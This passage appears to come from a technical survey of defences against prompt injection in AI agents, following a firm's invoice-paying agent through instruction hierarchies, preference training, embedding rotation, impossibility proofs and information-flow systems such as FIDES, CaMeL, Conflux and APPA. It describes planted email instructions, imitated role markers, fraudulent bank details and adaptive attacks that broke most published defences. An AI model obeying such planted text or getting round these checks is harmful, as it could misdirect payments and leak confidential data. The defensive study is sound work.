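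A firm can also set stricter controls for riskier actions. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading, a check at the server for medium-risk actions, and renewed approval from the account's owner for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. For the overdue accounts, Ava's agent could search the records and draft letters freely, but it could pay an invoice only after she authorizes that particular payment. Broad read access still carries some risk, because an agent that has read confidential contracts might quote them in a letter.

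The objection is hardest to answer when almost every useful step is risky and unpredictable. An agent that repairs a firm's servers at night may need to restart machines, change settings and delete files, in an order that depends on what has broken. The firm must choose between giving it wide authority and leaving the servers down until staff can repair them.

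## Provenance: training a model to tell instructions from data

Ava's agent can pay only this week's invoices, which limits what it can spend, but an email can still influence how it uses that permission. A supplier might email it a request to pay an invoice twice, or to include the list of suppliers in a reply. Developers therefore train models to follow the user's instructions and not those in documents. This rule depends on which channel each passage arrived through, such as Ava's keyboard or the mail tool, so a model can be trained to follow it only if the model receives that information.

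### How software marks the channel

A chat model receives the general instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools as a single sequence of tokens, with markers separating them. How far the model can rely on a marker depends on whether outside text can contain the same marker.

Some applications use ordinary text as a marker, such as a heading or a pair of XML tags (labels in angle brackets). Anyone can type these characters, so an email can give the model the same tokens as a genuine marker. Other applications use *reserved tokens*, which the software inserts itself. If an email spells out the name of a reserved token, the software deletes those characters or converts them into ordinary tokens. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the agent passes a list of texts and their roles to a software library, which adds the markers.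 The paper assumes that the library never lets a text leave its assigned role.

Reserved tokens make the rule learnable in principle. Suppose the same request for the supplier list appears once in Ava's message and once in an email. If the markers are typed text, an attacker can make the two inputs identical, and no training can teach the model to tell them apart. Reserved tokens keep the inputs different, so a model could follow the rule by treating everything between two markers as data. Bhattarai and Vu's warning that attackers can imitate role labels therefore applies fully only to typed markers. An attacker can still write text that resembles a reserved token, but this works only if the model responds to it as if it were a real marker.

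The software also has to assign the roles correctly. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found in *Confused ChatGPT* that third-party apps could add text with system-message priority to a ChatGPT conversation.

Even perfect markers show only which channel a message came through, not whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote the notice about the new bank account. The agent also can't ignore every request in an email, because an invoice is a request for payment and Ava has told the agent to act on invoices. In practice, the rule lets the agent take facts for Ava's task from an email, but not new tasks.

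### Training on conflicts between roles

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between the levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user.

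*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest role. At each level, *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't. An instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one. If the firm's system message allows payments only to registered accounts, an email that asks for payment to another account has no effect. Taken literally, the definition still allows an email to add a task that no higher role has forbidden, so the system message should also state that emails cannot give the agent instructions.

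Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, where a short program could check whether the model had followed the higher-priority instruction. A second model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on the model being trained, and revised them. The grader in this training has access to the deciding fact because the developers chose the role for each instruction.

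The average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against it. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed, but on ordinary chat requests the retrained model won 66% of comparisons with an older model, while the original had won 71%. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61% instead of 77%.

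### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn from pairs of answers. The developers take an ordinary task, such as giving a recipe for a dish, and insert an unrelated question into the data. The preferred answer, *y*₊, does the original task. The rejected answer, *y*₋, responds to the inserted question. Training then reduces the loss

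−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*y*₊)/*π*₀(*y*₊)) − log(*π*(*y*₋)/*π*₀(*y*₋))]),

where *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give an answer, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), and *β* is a scaling constant. The loss falls as *y*₊ becomes more likely, and *y*₋ less likely, than in the original model.

Chen and colleagues found that when this method always put the inserted question at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. After they put about half of the inserted questions at the beginning instead, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks when there was no attack, up from 15.5%. The original model, before any training against injections, had completed 59.8%. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of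 the time against the improved model and 14.7% against the original.

### Giving data its own representation

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Usually a word gets the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the model has to infer from the markers whether the word belongs to an instruction. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embedding of every token that arrives as data. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing something.

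Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks, and tested them on single requests. The comparison models had special tokens around data and a prompt explaining them. Rotation cut the average rate of successful attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of planted instructions and from 45% to 36% on another. An earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned list of numbers to the embeddings instead of rotating them, did little better than the special tokens. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* likewise found that ISE affects how readily a model refuses more than how accurately it resolves conflicts.

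In the rotated version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. But attacks on the model succeeded 41.3% of the time on one benchmark, only slightly less often than the 43.3% without rotation. The deciding fact was available inside the model, but the model often did not use it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a similar problem in four models that use standard role markers. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activity while the models processed identical web text under different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. When they then marked real user messages as tool output, the classifiers still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the marker.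 In 1,000 attacks on an agent, the planted text that the classifiers rated least likely to be user text succeeded 2% of the time, while the text they rated most likely succeeded 70% of the time.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly memorize known attacks. The retrained GPT-5-Mini was not among the four models, and its gains extended to kinds of attack that were absent from its training. It is still unclear whether the model relies on the markers or on a broader memory of suspicious phrases.

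### Do the impossibility proofs hold?

Two papers from 2026 argue that training can never make this separation fully reliable. Theorem 3.3 of Bhattarai and Vu assumes that instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one stream of tokens, and that the choice of what to treat as a command depends only on the content and the model's own computation, with no trusted component outside the model having verified where each passage came from. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds that an attacker can write some text that the model will, with non-zero probability, treat as a trusted instruction. According to the proof sketch, a learned boundary depends on content, so an attacker who chooses the content can find some that falls on the wrong side.

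For typed markers the conclusion is correct, because the attacker can reproduce a trusted passage exactly. For other markers, the sketch doesn't prove its claim that a successful text exists. "Non-zero probability" is also a very weak condition. Language models usually pick each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some chance, so almost any output has a non-zero probability with or without an attack. Bhattarai and Vu are right that training provides no deterministic guarantee, which matters most where one wrong payment would be costly. They do not claim that every deployment will be successfully attacked.

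Pant and colleagues consider a different property, *semantic-faithful control*. A model has this property if decisions such as whether to refuse or call a tool depend on what an untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. They assume that instructions and data share internal representations, that the architecture does not enforce a separation between them, and that the model's decisions depend on these representations.

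Their proof relies on three claims. The representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, so the model cannot always recover a text's origin. Untrusted text influences decisions through attention, the calculation by which each position in the sequence draws on others. Developers can train on only some of the endless ways to encode a request, so good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. These claims show that the model may treat a new encoding differently, but the proof's last step wrongly infers that it does. A model that refuses every tool call would be useless, but it treats all encodings alike and so has the property perfectly. The argument does establish that finite training cannot certify the property, much as Santos-Grueiro showed that finite tests cannot certify a model's behaviour.

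Semantic-faithful control is also not the rule Ava's firm needs, because a model could satisfy it by obeying every request in every email, however the request was encoded.

The theorems apply differently to the ways of marking data.

| How the system separates data | Does Bhattarai and Vu's theorem apply? | Does Pant and colleagues' theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Markers that anyone can type | Yes | Yes |
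| Reserved tokens that outside text cannot contain | No, if the software that adds them counts as a trusted component | Yes, because nothing forces the model to respect them |
| Rotated embeddings | No, on the same condition | No, according to the paper |
| Separate encoders (networks that process instructions and data apart) | No, because there is no single stream | No, if only a restricted interface connects them |

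The exemption for rotated embeddings is hard to justify. Pant and colleagues write that ASIDE provides exactly the separation their result calls for, but rotation only labels the data. Attention still carries the data into the model's decisions, as it does with reserved tokens, and the attack rates show that labeling alone is not enough. Separate encoders do more than label the data only to the extent that the interface restricts what passes through. If the full meaning of an email reaches the part of the model that chooses actions, so can a request in it. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorizes actions, including flow-tracking designs such as CaMeL.

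### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Neither theorem rules out training a model to respect reserved tokens very reliably, but so far determined attackers have usually defeated trained defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including Meta-SecAlign, with methods adapted to each. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for most of the defences. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adapted attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule.

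*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine secret-keeping set-ups against an attacking program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easier because it could detect a known secret from the response text alone.

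### When resistance damages the text

A model can resist a planted instruction by treating it as data or by ignoring it. Tests that count successful attacks score both as safe, but a model that leaves a sentence out of a translation because it resembles a command has translated badly. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 tests that distinguish the two. In one, the model must list the universities named in a document that includes a planted question asking which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers the question, its output contains "California". If it treats the question as data, it adds Stanford to the list. If it ignores the question, it lists only the other universities. The remaining tests involve counting, translating and editing.

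Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of tests in which the model does not obey the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, and GPT-5.4 reached 74.0% security and 83.2% fidelity. The table shows the effect of several defences on Llama 3.1 8B. Its last column gives the share of outputs that treated the inserted text as data.

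| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Security | Fidelity | Handled the text as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens (adds a few trained tokens to the prompt) | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |

The trade-off looks less strict in the last column than in the fidelity scores. An output that only answers the inserted question doesn't count as ignoring it, so a model can obey an attack without lowering its fidelity score. SecAlign lowered fidelity by 18 points but raised the share of outputs that handled the text as data by 17 points. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note on the same study, covers the 574 tests in which the undefended model obeyed the inserted question. The model handled the question as data in 54% of these tests with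 SecAlign and 27% with DefensiveTokens, and dropped it in 37% and 60%, respectively.

Hermon and colleagues reduced the loss by further training the SecAlign version to prefer handling the text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. They left all the editing tests out of this training. On those tests, the retrained model ignored the text 16.8% of the time, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it about 1% of the time. The attacks in the study were fixed in advance, so the result does not show that the retrained model would withstand an attacker who adapts.

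When a model can't tell whether a passage is dangerous, it should weigh the harm of dropping a safe passage against the harm of keeping a dangerous one. A translation service should keep almost everything, while an agent that moves money should drop passages on fairly weak evidence of danger.

Ignoring text can cause problems for a payments agent too, because a supplier's email may include a legitimate instruction, such as to quote a reference number with the payment or to deduct a credit note from the total. In 252 tests with tools, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the tool call the attacker wanted, but they ignored the inserted text in 27% to 47% of cases. Before relying on a model trained to resist injections, Ava's firm could have it list every request in a sample of old supplier emails and compare the list with one made by a clerk.

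## Provenance: tracking where data came from outside the model

Training can make a model less likely to obey instructions in a supplier's email, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them. The software around the model has access to the email's origin, so the program that fetches the email can label it as coming from outside the firm. Other programs can carry the label along as the agent works and block any action that the label rules out. This method, which security engineers call *information-flow control*, doesn't require judging whether the email is honest.

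### Labels and the rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft that works this way. In its simplest form, a label records whether data is trusted or untrusted and whether it is public or confidential.

When an agent derives new data from old, the new data needs a label at least as restrictive as that of every source. A summary of a trusted report and an untrusted email is untrusted. Write ⊑ for "no more restrictive than", so that trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ confidential. Two labels combine into their *join*, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example,

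(trusted, confidential) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, confidential).

An ordered set in which any two labels have a join is a *lattice*. (The full definition also requires a counterpart in the other direction, which these systems don't use.)

A label can also list the people who may read the data. Combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the finance director, a clerk and Ava may read a contract, and the director, the clerk and an auditor may read a budget, then only the director and the clerk may read a memo that draws on both. To track trust, a label can list everyone who might have written the data, and combining two labels merges the lists.

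Costa and colleagues check the labels just before each tool call, using two basic rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the decision to act and all the inputs are trusted. A tool may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second rule alone would not stop a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can reveal.

### The changed bank details, step by step

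Suppose the firm labels its own records trusted and confidential, Ava's requests trusted and public, and emails from outside untrusted and public. The payment tool requires trusted data but accepts confidential data, because the bank needs account numbers. The tool for emailing outsiders accepts only public data. The agent's context has a single label, the join of the labels on everything in it.

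| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Ava asks the agent to pay the packaging supplier | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent looks up the supplier in the register | Trusted, confidential | Trusted, confidential |
| The agent opens the email with the $18,400 invoice and the new account number | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, confidential |
| The agent requests a transfer to the new account | Untrusted, confidential | Untrusted, confidential |

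The check refuses the transfer because the transfer is labeled untrusted. It would refuse even if the notice were genuine, and no wording in the email could change that. If the email also asked for a list of suppliers, the agent could not send one in reply, because its context is now confidential.

The firm can still pay while keeping the email's text out of the decision. A clerk phones the supplier on a number the firm already had, confirms the new account and enters it in the register. The software then restarts the agent with an empty context.

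| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Ava repeats her request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the purchase order for $18,400 | Trusted, confidential | Trusted, confidential |
| The agent reads the new account number in the register | Trusted, confidential | Trusted, confidential |
| The agent requests the transfer | Trusted, confidential | Trusted, confidential |

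This time the transfer passes the check. These labels don't record whether someone with enough authority approved the sum, so the payment program must still confirm that. The clerk has also turned an untrusted number into a trusted one, so the protection now depends on that phone call.

### Why labels pile up in a model

Software can trace which cells in a spreadsheet went into a total, but a language model computes each token from its whole context. Any sentence it has read may have affected any word it writes. Costa and colleagues therefore label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. This is safe but indiscriminate, so once Ava's agent has opened one outside email, the check also blocks its $4,000 payment to the cleaning company, which the email never mentioned.

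*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that under such a scheme a label can only become more restrictive, so reading more cannot lift a refusal that depends on it. With *n* possible readers and *m* levels of trust, a label can tighten at most *n* + *m* − 1 times. For three readers and two levels, that is four times, after which the data is untrusted and nobody may read it.

An agent that reads email all day can soon do very little. On the simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that simple labels with checks cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, even without an attack.

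### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

One answer is to stop the model that chooses actions from reading untrusted text. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this in 2023 as the *dual LLM pattern*. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, and the privileged model sees only the variables' names. The privileged model can ask a tool to send a variable's contents to Ava without reading them, so its context stays trusted. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Willison's version also lets the privileged model see answers chosen from a fixed list, such as the category an email belongs to.

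A hostile email can still make the quarantined model produce a bad output, such as an empty summary, but it cannot make the privileged model call a different tool.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds a complete system on this idea. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works. A planner translates the user's request into a program before any tool runs. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step has to extract something from untrusted text. Each value carries records of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL's term for these records is "capabilities", but they are not the permission tokens that Hardy described. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a policy for that tool.

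For Ava's request, the program might find the supplier's invoice, use the quarantined model to extract the amount, look up the account in the register, and make the payment. The email cannot add a step or substitute an account, because the planner finished writing the program before anything opened the email. The email can still supply a false amount, which the payment tool's policy could prevent by requiring the amount to come from a purchase order. Girrens and Wang note that such policies can express rules that simple labels cannot, but that the guarantee then depends on someone having written every policy correctly.

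Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan also can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL therefore can't handle requests like "do whatever the director's email asks".

FIDES is more flexible. It hides a piece of data in a variable only if the data would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner can still read everything else. The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading it, query the quarantined model about it, or open it and accept a more restrictive label from then on. After fetching the suspicious email, Ava's agent could still pay the cleaning company, as long as it left the email's text hidden. Policies can also treat each input to a tool separately. For example, a policy might allow untrusted text in a message to a colleague if the recipient and the decision to send the message are trusted.

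FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry. Suppose the software forces the quarantined model to answer yes or no when the planner asks whether an email announces new bank details. A fraudster can make the answer wrong but can't fit an account number into it. The firm might accept an untrusted yes or no, but not untrusted text, as grounds for sending the invoice to a clerk. It would need to limit how many such answers it accepts, because ten of them can encode 1,024 different messages. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

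### The cost in finished tasks and tokens

The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, from the tests by Costa and colleagues.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple labels with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

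Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where many tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. In many of the banking failures, FIDES worked as intended, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions.

Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the agent without labels, 21 times against FIDES with its checks turned off, and never with the checks on. Two choices by Costa and colleagues made zero easier to reach. They marked as untrusted every field that some attack in the benchmark used, though a firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also didn't count apparent successes that the policies permitted or that only altered text, though an altered summary can still do harm if Ava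 acts on it.

The attacks in AgentDojo have since become too weak to be a good test of security. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL and their own system with four newer models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. All four models resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks, even with policy checks turned off. AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how much ordinary work a defence prevents. According to Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30%.

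With GPT-4o, an agent with simple labels used an estimated 1,000 input tokens per banking task and FIDES used about 7,700, which raised the estimated price per task from 0.4 to 1.5 cents. On office tasks, the price rose from 1.0 to 1.7 cents. For a firm that pays invoices, the unfinished tasks would matter much more than this increase.

Hiding text can also lead an agent to decide with less information. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. The payment descriptions were hidden because they were untrusted, so GPT-4o judged by the amounts alone, called a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed this because the model had seen only trusted data.

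FIDES guarantees secrecy only for data that the agent copies from one place to another. An outsider can still infer secrets from the agent's choice of tools, such as from whether it asked the bank for a loan after reading the cash forecast. A simple monitor cannot detect such leaks in a single run, so preventing them requires a stricter rule. Costa and colleagues consider that rule too restrictive because it would in effect forbid every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

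### Permission from everyone who influenced an action

FIDES and CaMeL both need someone to decide which sources to trust and to write policies for the tools. Conflux instead uses an organisation's existing permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, who argue that a reliable check needs facts from outside the model, designed Conflux to record every principal whose information influenced an action and to allow the action only if all of those principals have permission to perform it.

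Each new influence can only shrink this set, so what the agent reads before it acts matters. Suppose one clerk may issue refunds and another may order stock, and each leaves the agent a note. An agent that reads both notes before acting can do neither job, but it can do both if the software handles each note in a separate run. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore propose planning what the agent reads in what order, and what it reads separately.

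Conflux and CaMeL differ most clearly when a document has to supply a value. In the paper's example, one employee asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a colleague's report. The request already specifies the tool and the record, so CaMeL's planner can write this step without opening the report. The record tool's policy then determines whether a value from the report is acceptable. Conflux permits the update only if both employees are allowed to update customer records.

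If the colleague lacks that permission, a loosely written CaMeL policy would let them change the record through the agent, while Conflux would block the change. But Conflux would also block it if the colleague's job were to report statuses for others to enter, a case that a careful CaMeL policy could allow.

The rule is so strict that Conflux would block every payment whose amount came from an invoice. The supplier influences the payment by setting the amount, and no supplier has permission to spend the firm's money. Ava's firm would have to define a narrower action, such as paying an invoice that matches a purchase order, and give suppliers permission for that.

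Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action goes beyond the permissions of anyone who influenced it, under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires of Ava's firm |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The agent has no way to pay, or to take any other action the rule covers, except through Conflux |
| Accurate provenance | The records name everyone who influenced the action, and copying a text doesn't erase its original author |
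| Conformance | The software applies the rule exactly as stated |
| Binding and recheck | Conflux checks permissions again at the moment of payment, and the bank receives the same payment that Conflux checked |
| A known context | Conflux has at least one recorded principal and no input of unknown origin |

Given these assumptions, the proof is short, because a check that consults everyone in a complete record can't miss anyone. Keeping such a record is the hard part. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call accurate provenance the most contestable assumption, and they use the gateway that withholds a colleague's note as an example of how it can fail.

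There is little evidence that Conflux works in practice. Its evaluation tools search small formal models of the system, and the reference model for one tool has a single principal and a single action. The AgentDojo runs used only small language models on tasks that read data and changed nothing. Those runs cannot show whether Conflux stops a harmful action or how much useful work it prevents, and the paper makes no claim about usefulness.

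### Endorsement and declassification

The clerk who phoned the supplier changed an account number's label from untrusted to trusted, a step called *endorsement*. *Declassification* is the equivalent step for secrecy, and it lets someone read data whose label had excluded them. The finance director declassifies a contract by agreeing to send it to an outside auditor. A firm needs both steps, because without them no outside information could lead to a payment and no confidential document could leave the firm. People can also make mistakes at either step, as when a clerk endorses a fraudster's account number.

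Ordinary code can sometimes endorse data, for example by matching an invoice to a purchase order. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also upgrade a document after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Any attack the classifier misses then gets a trusted label.

FIDES can base declassification on whether the agent has read untrusted data. Suppose Ava asks the agent to email the supplier list to the auditor, who is not among the list's permitted readers. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, the policy can allow the release on the assumption that it is intentional. If the agent has already opened an outside email, the check blocks the release. This is called *robust declassification* because an attacker's text cannot cause the release.

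A person can approve actions one by one or endorse the data behind them. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, each of which needs a tool that requires trusted input. If the person endorses the email, the agent can do all ten jobs after one interruption instead of ten. But the endorsement also covers any instruction that a fraudster has slipped into the list. The person might miss it when reading the email, and approving each action separately would give them a second chance to notice it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against offering declassification in the same way. Their agent asks for approval of each release because whether to release a private document depends too much on the occasion.

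### Getting more work done without losing the guarantee

Planners in FIDES and CaMeL aren't given the rules the software enforces, so they run into avoidable refusals. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to fix this. It gives the planner its context's label and each tool's requirements. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must write down its reason and the tools it will call next. It can then ask a person to endorse the contents, or open them without endorsement if it won't need any restricted tools afterwards.

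The table shows results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo. The last column adds up the human decisions needed across all completed tasks.

| Agent | Completed with no human decisions | Completed with unlimited human decisions | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, with approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Simple labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
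| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without human help than FIDES (42.5% versus 50.3%), and its longer prompts and extra planning steps roughly tripled the input tokens on banking tasks. The figures also assume that a person would approve every action in a successful run. The guarantee still holds because the same label check decides when the agent needs a person, and the planner affects only how often that happens. A mistaken endorsement can still defeat the guarantee.

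APPA deals with two other obstacles. One is that a firm may have hundreds of tools but labels for only a few of them. APPA marks the output of an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive action depends on that output. A program called a *cast* must then supply a label, which cannot exceed a limit set in advance. If no cast applies, APPA blocks the action. Labelling only some tools is as safe as labelling all of them if every cast supplies a label at least as strict as the correct one.

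The other obstacle is that reading untrusted data restricts everything the agent does afterwards. APPA lets the agent read such data in a branch, a disposable copy of the conversation, so that the restrictive label applies to the copy and not the original. The branch can return a short answer in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software then discards the rest. A fraudster can still make the branch return a false ticket number, so the firm has to decide whether to trust these answers. When APPA blocks an action, it lists ways to proceed, such as getting approval for that exact call. The approval changes no labels and expires with the call. A person, a fixed rule or another model can give it, but if a model does, the exception depends on a learned check.

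In tests with three models, Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attacks on APPA in 1,320 runs, and it completed 64% to 91% of tasks. On a set of 20 company workflows, two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. That comparison is unfair to FIDES, as the paper partly acknowledges, because FIDES was given policies that omitted several rules the workflows tested, such as the required order of steps. Removing APPA's recovery methods gave better evidence that they matter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the workflow runs, but only 56.5% without branches and 35% without the lists of remedies. Attacks failed in all these versions.

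Data can also lose its label when an agent saves it to memory. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent's memory keeps the number but not its label, Monday's untrusted data looks like part of the firm's own records on Tuesday. Their system, SPA, stores the label with each saved item and shows the planner only a description of the item. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan in a small special-purpose language, and a checker follows the labels through every step before any tool runs. A step also counts as untrusted if untrusted data determines whether it happens. The checker treats secrecy in the same way, so SPA also covers leaks through the agent's choices that FIDES does not cover.

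With GPT-5.4-nano, turning on these strict label checks cut completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checker rejected plans that used a tool's output in a more sensitive tool. The checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero. The rate was already low because the planner never reads untrusted text. In a version where tasks stretch over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks barely test the delayed attacks that SPA is meant to stop.

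Zhou and colleagues rely on programming languages that already enforce such rules. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have. A type checker rejects any program with forbidden effects before it runs. To control information flow, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library, LIO, which tracks labels while the program runs and stops it at a forbidden flow. Researchers have studied LIO for years and proved properties of it, so a firm doesn't have to trust a new label system. A sub-agent that has read untrusted text can still use any tool its new label permits, whereas Willison's quarantined model can use none. Partly for this reason, ELBA completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on.

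Because the models resisted the ordinary attacks, Zhou and colleagues also simulated attacks that had already succeeded, by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text. With policies on, none of the attackers reached their goals in 735 runs for each of four models, compared with up to 42% with policies off. This is stronger evidence for the policies than having no successful attacks in the original tests, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing anything wrong. The agents completed 40% to 48% of the users' tasks with policies on, down from 67% to 76% with them off.

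All these systems label a model's output according to everything the model read. *Learned taint tracking* tries to estimate which parts of the context affected the output and ignore the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues describe two versions. A 2024 method by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues looks for a subset of the messages that accounts for the model's response, then has the model generate the response again from that subset alone. The discarded messages can then affect the new response only through the choice of subset, so much of the guarantee remains. RTBAS, a system from 2025, instead estimates influence from the model's attention or uses another model to judge it. If the estimate misses a fraudster's influence on a value, that value gets a trusted label. Ava's firm might accept that risk when the agent sorts invoices into folders, but for a payment the firm would again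 be relying on a learned check, which the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

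## Who is asking, and what they will do with the answer

FIDES and similar systems treat whatever arrives through Ava's session as trusted. If the session receives a request for every supplier's account number, a label can record that the request came from her account, but not whether she typed it or what she intends to do with the numbers.

Companies that offer models to the public face the same difficulty with *dual-use* work, where one answer can serve a good purpose or a harmful one. A security tester needs code that exploits a flaw to show a client how serious it is, but a criminal can use the same code to break in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes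 blood pressure crash.

### Evidence that attackers can copy

A model can consider more than the request itself. The user may claim to be a tester, paste in a letter of authorization, or have a long history of ordinary defensive questions. But an attacker can produce all of these. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, prove that when attackers can copy the evidence a safeguard relies on, any useful level of help to honest users fixes a minimum level of help to attackers. A developer therefore has to give up at least one of three things:

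- *Useful capability*: honest users get answers that really help with dual-use tasks.
- *Reliable safety*: attackers get little help, even when they imitate honest users as well as they can.
- *Open access*: people can use the model without proving anything that an attacker could not also fake.

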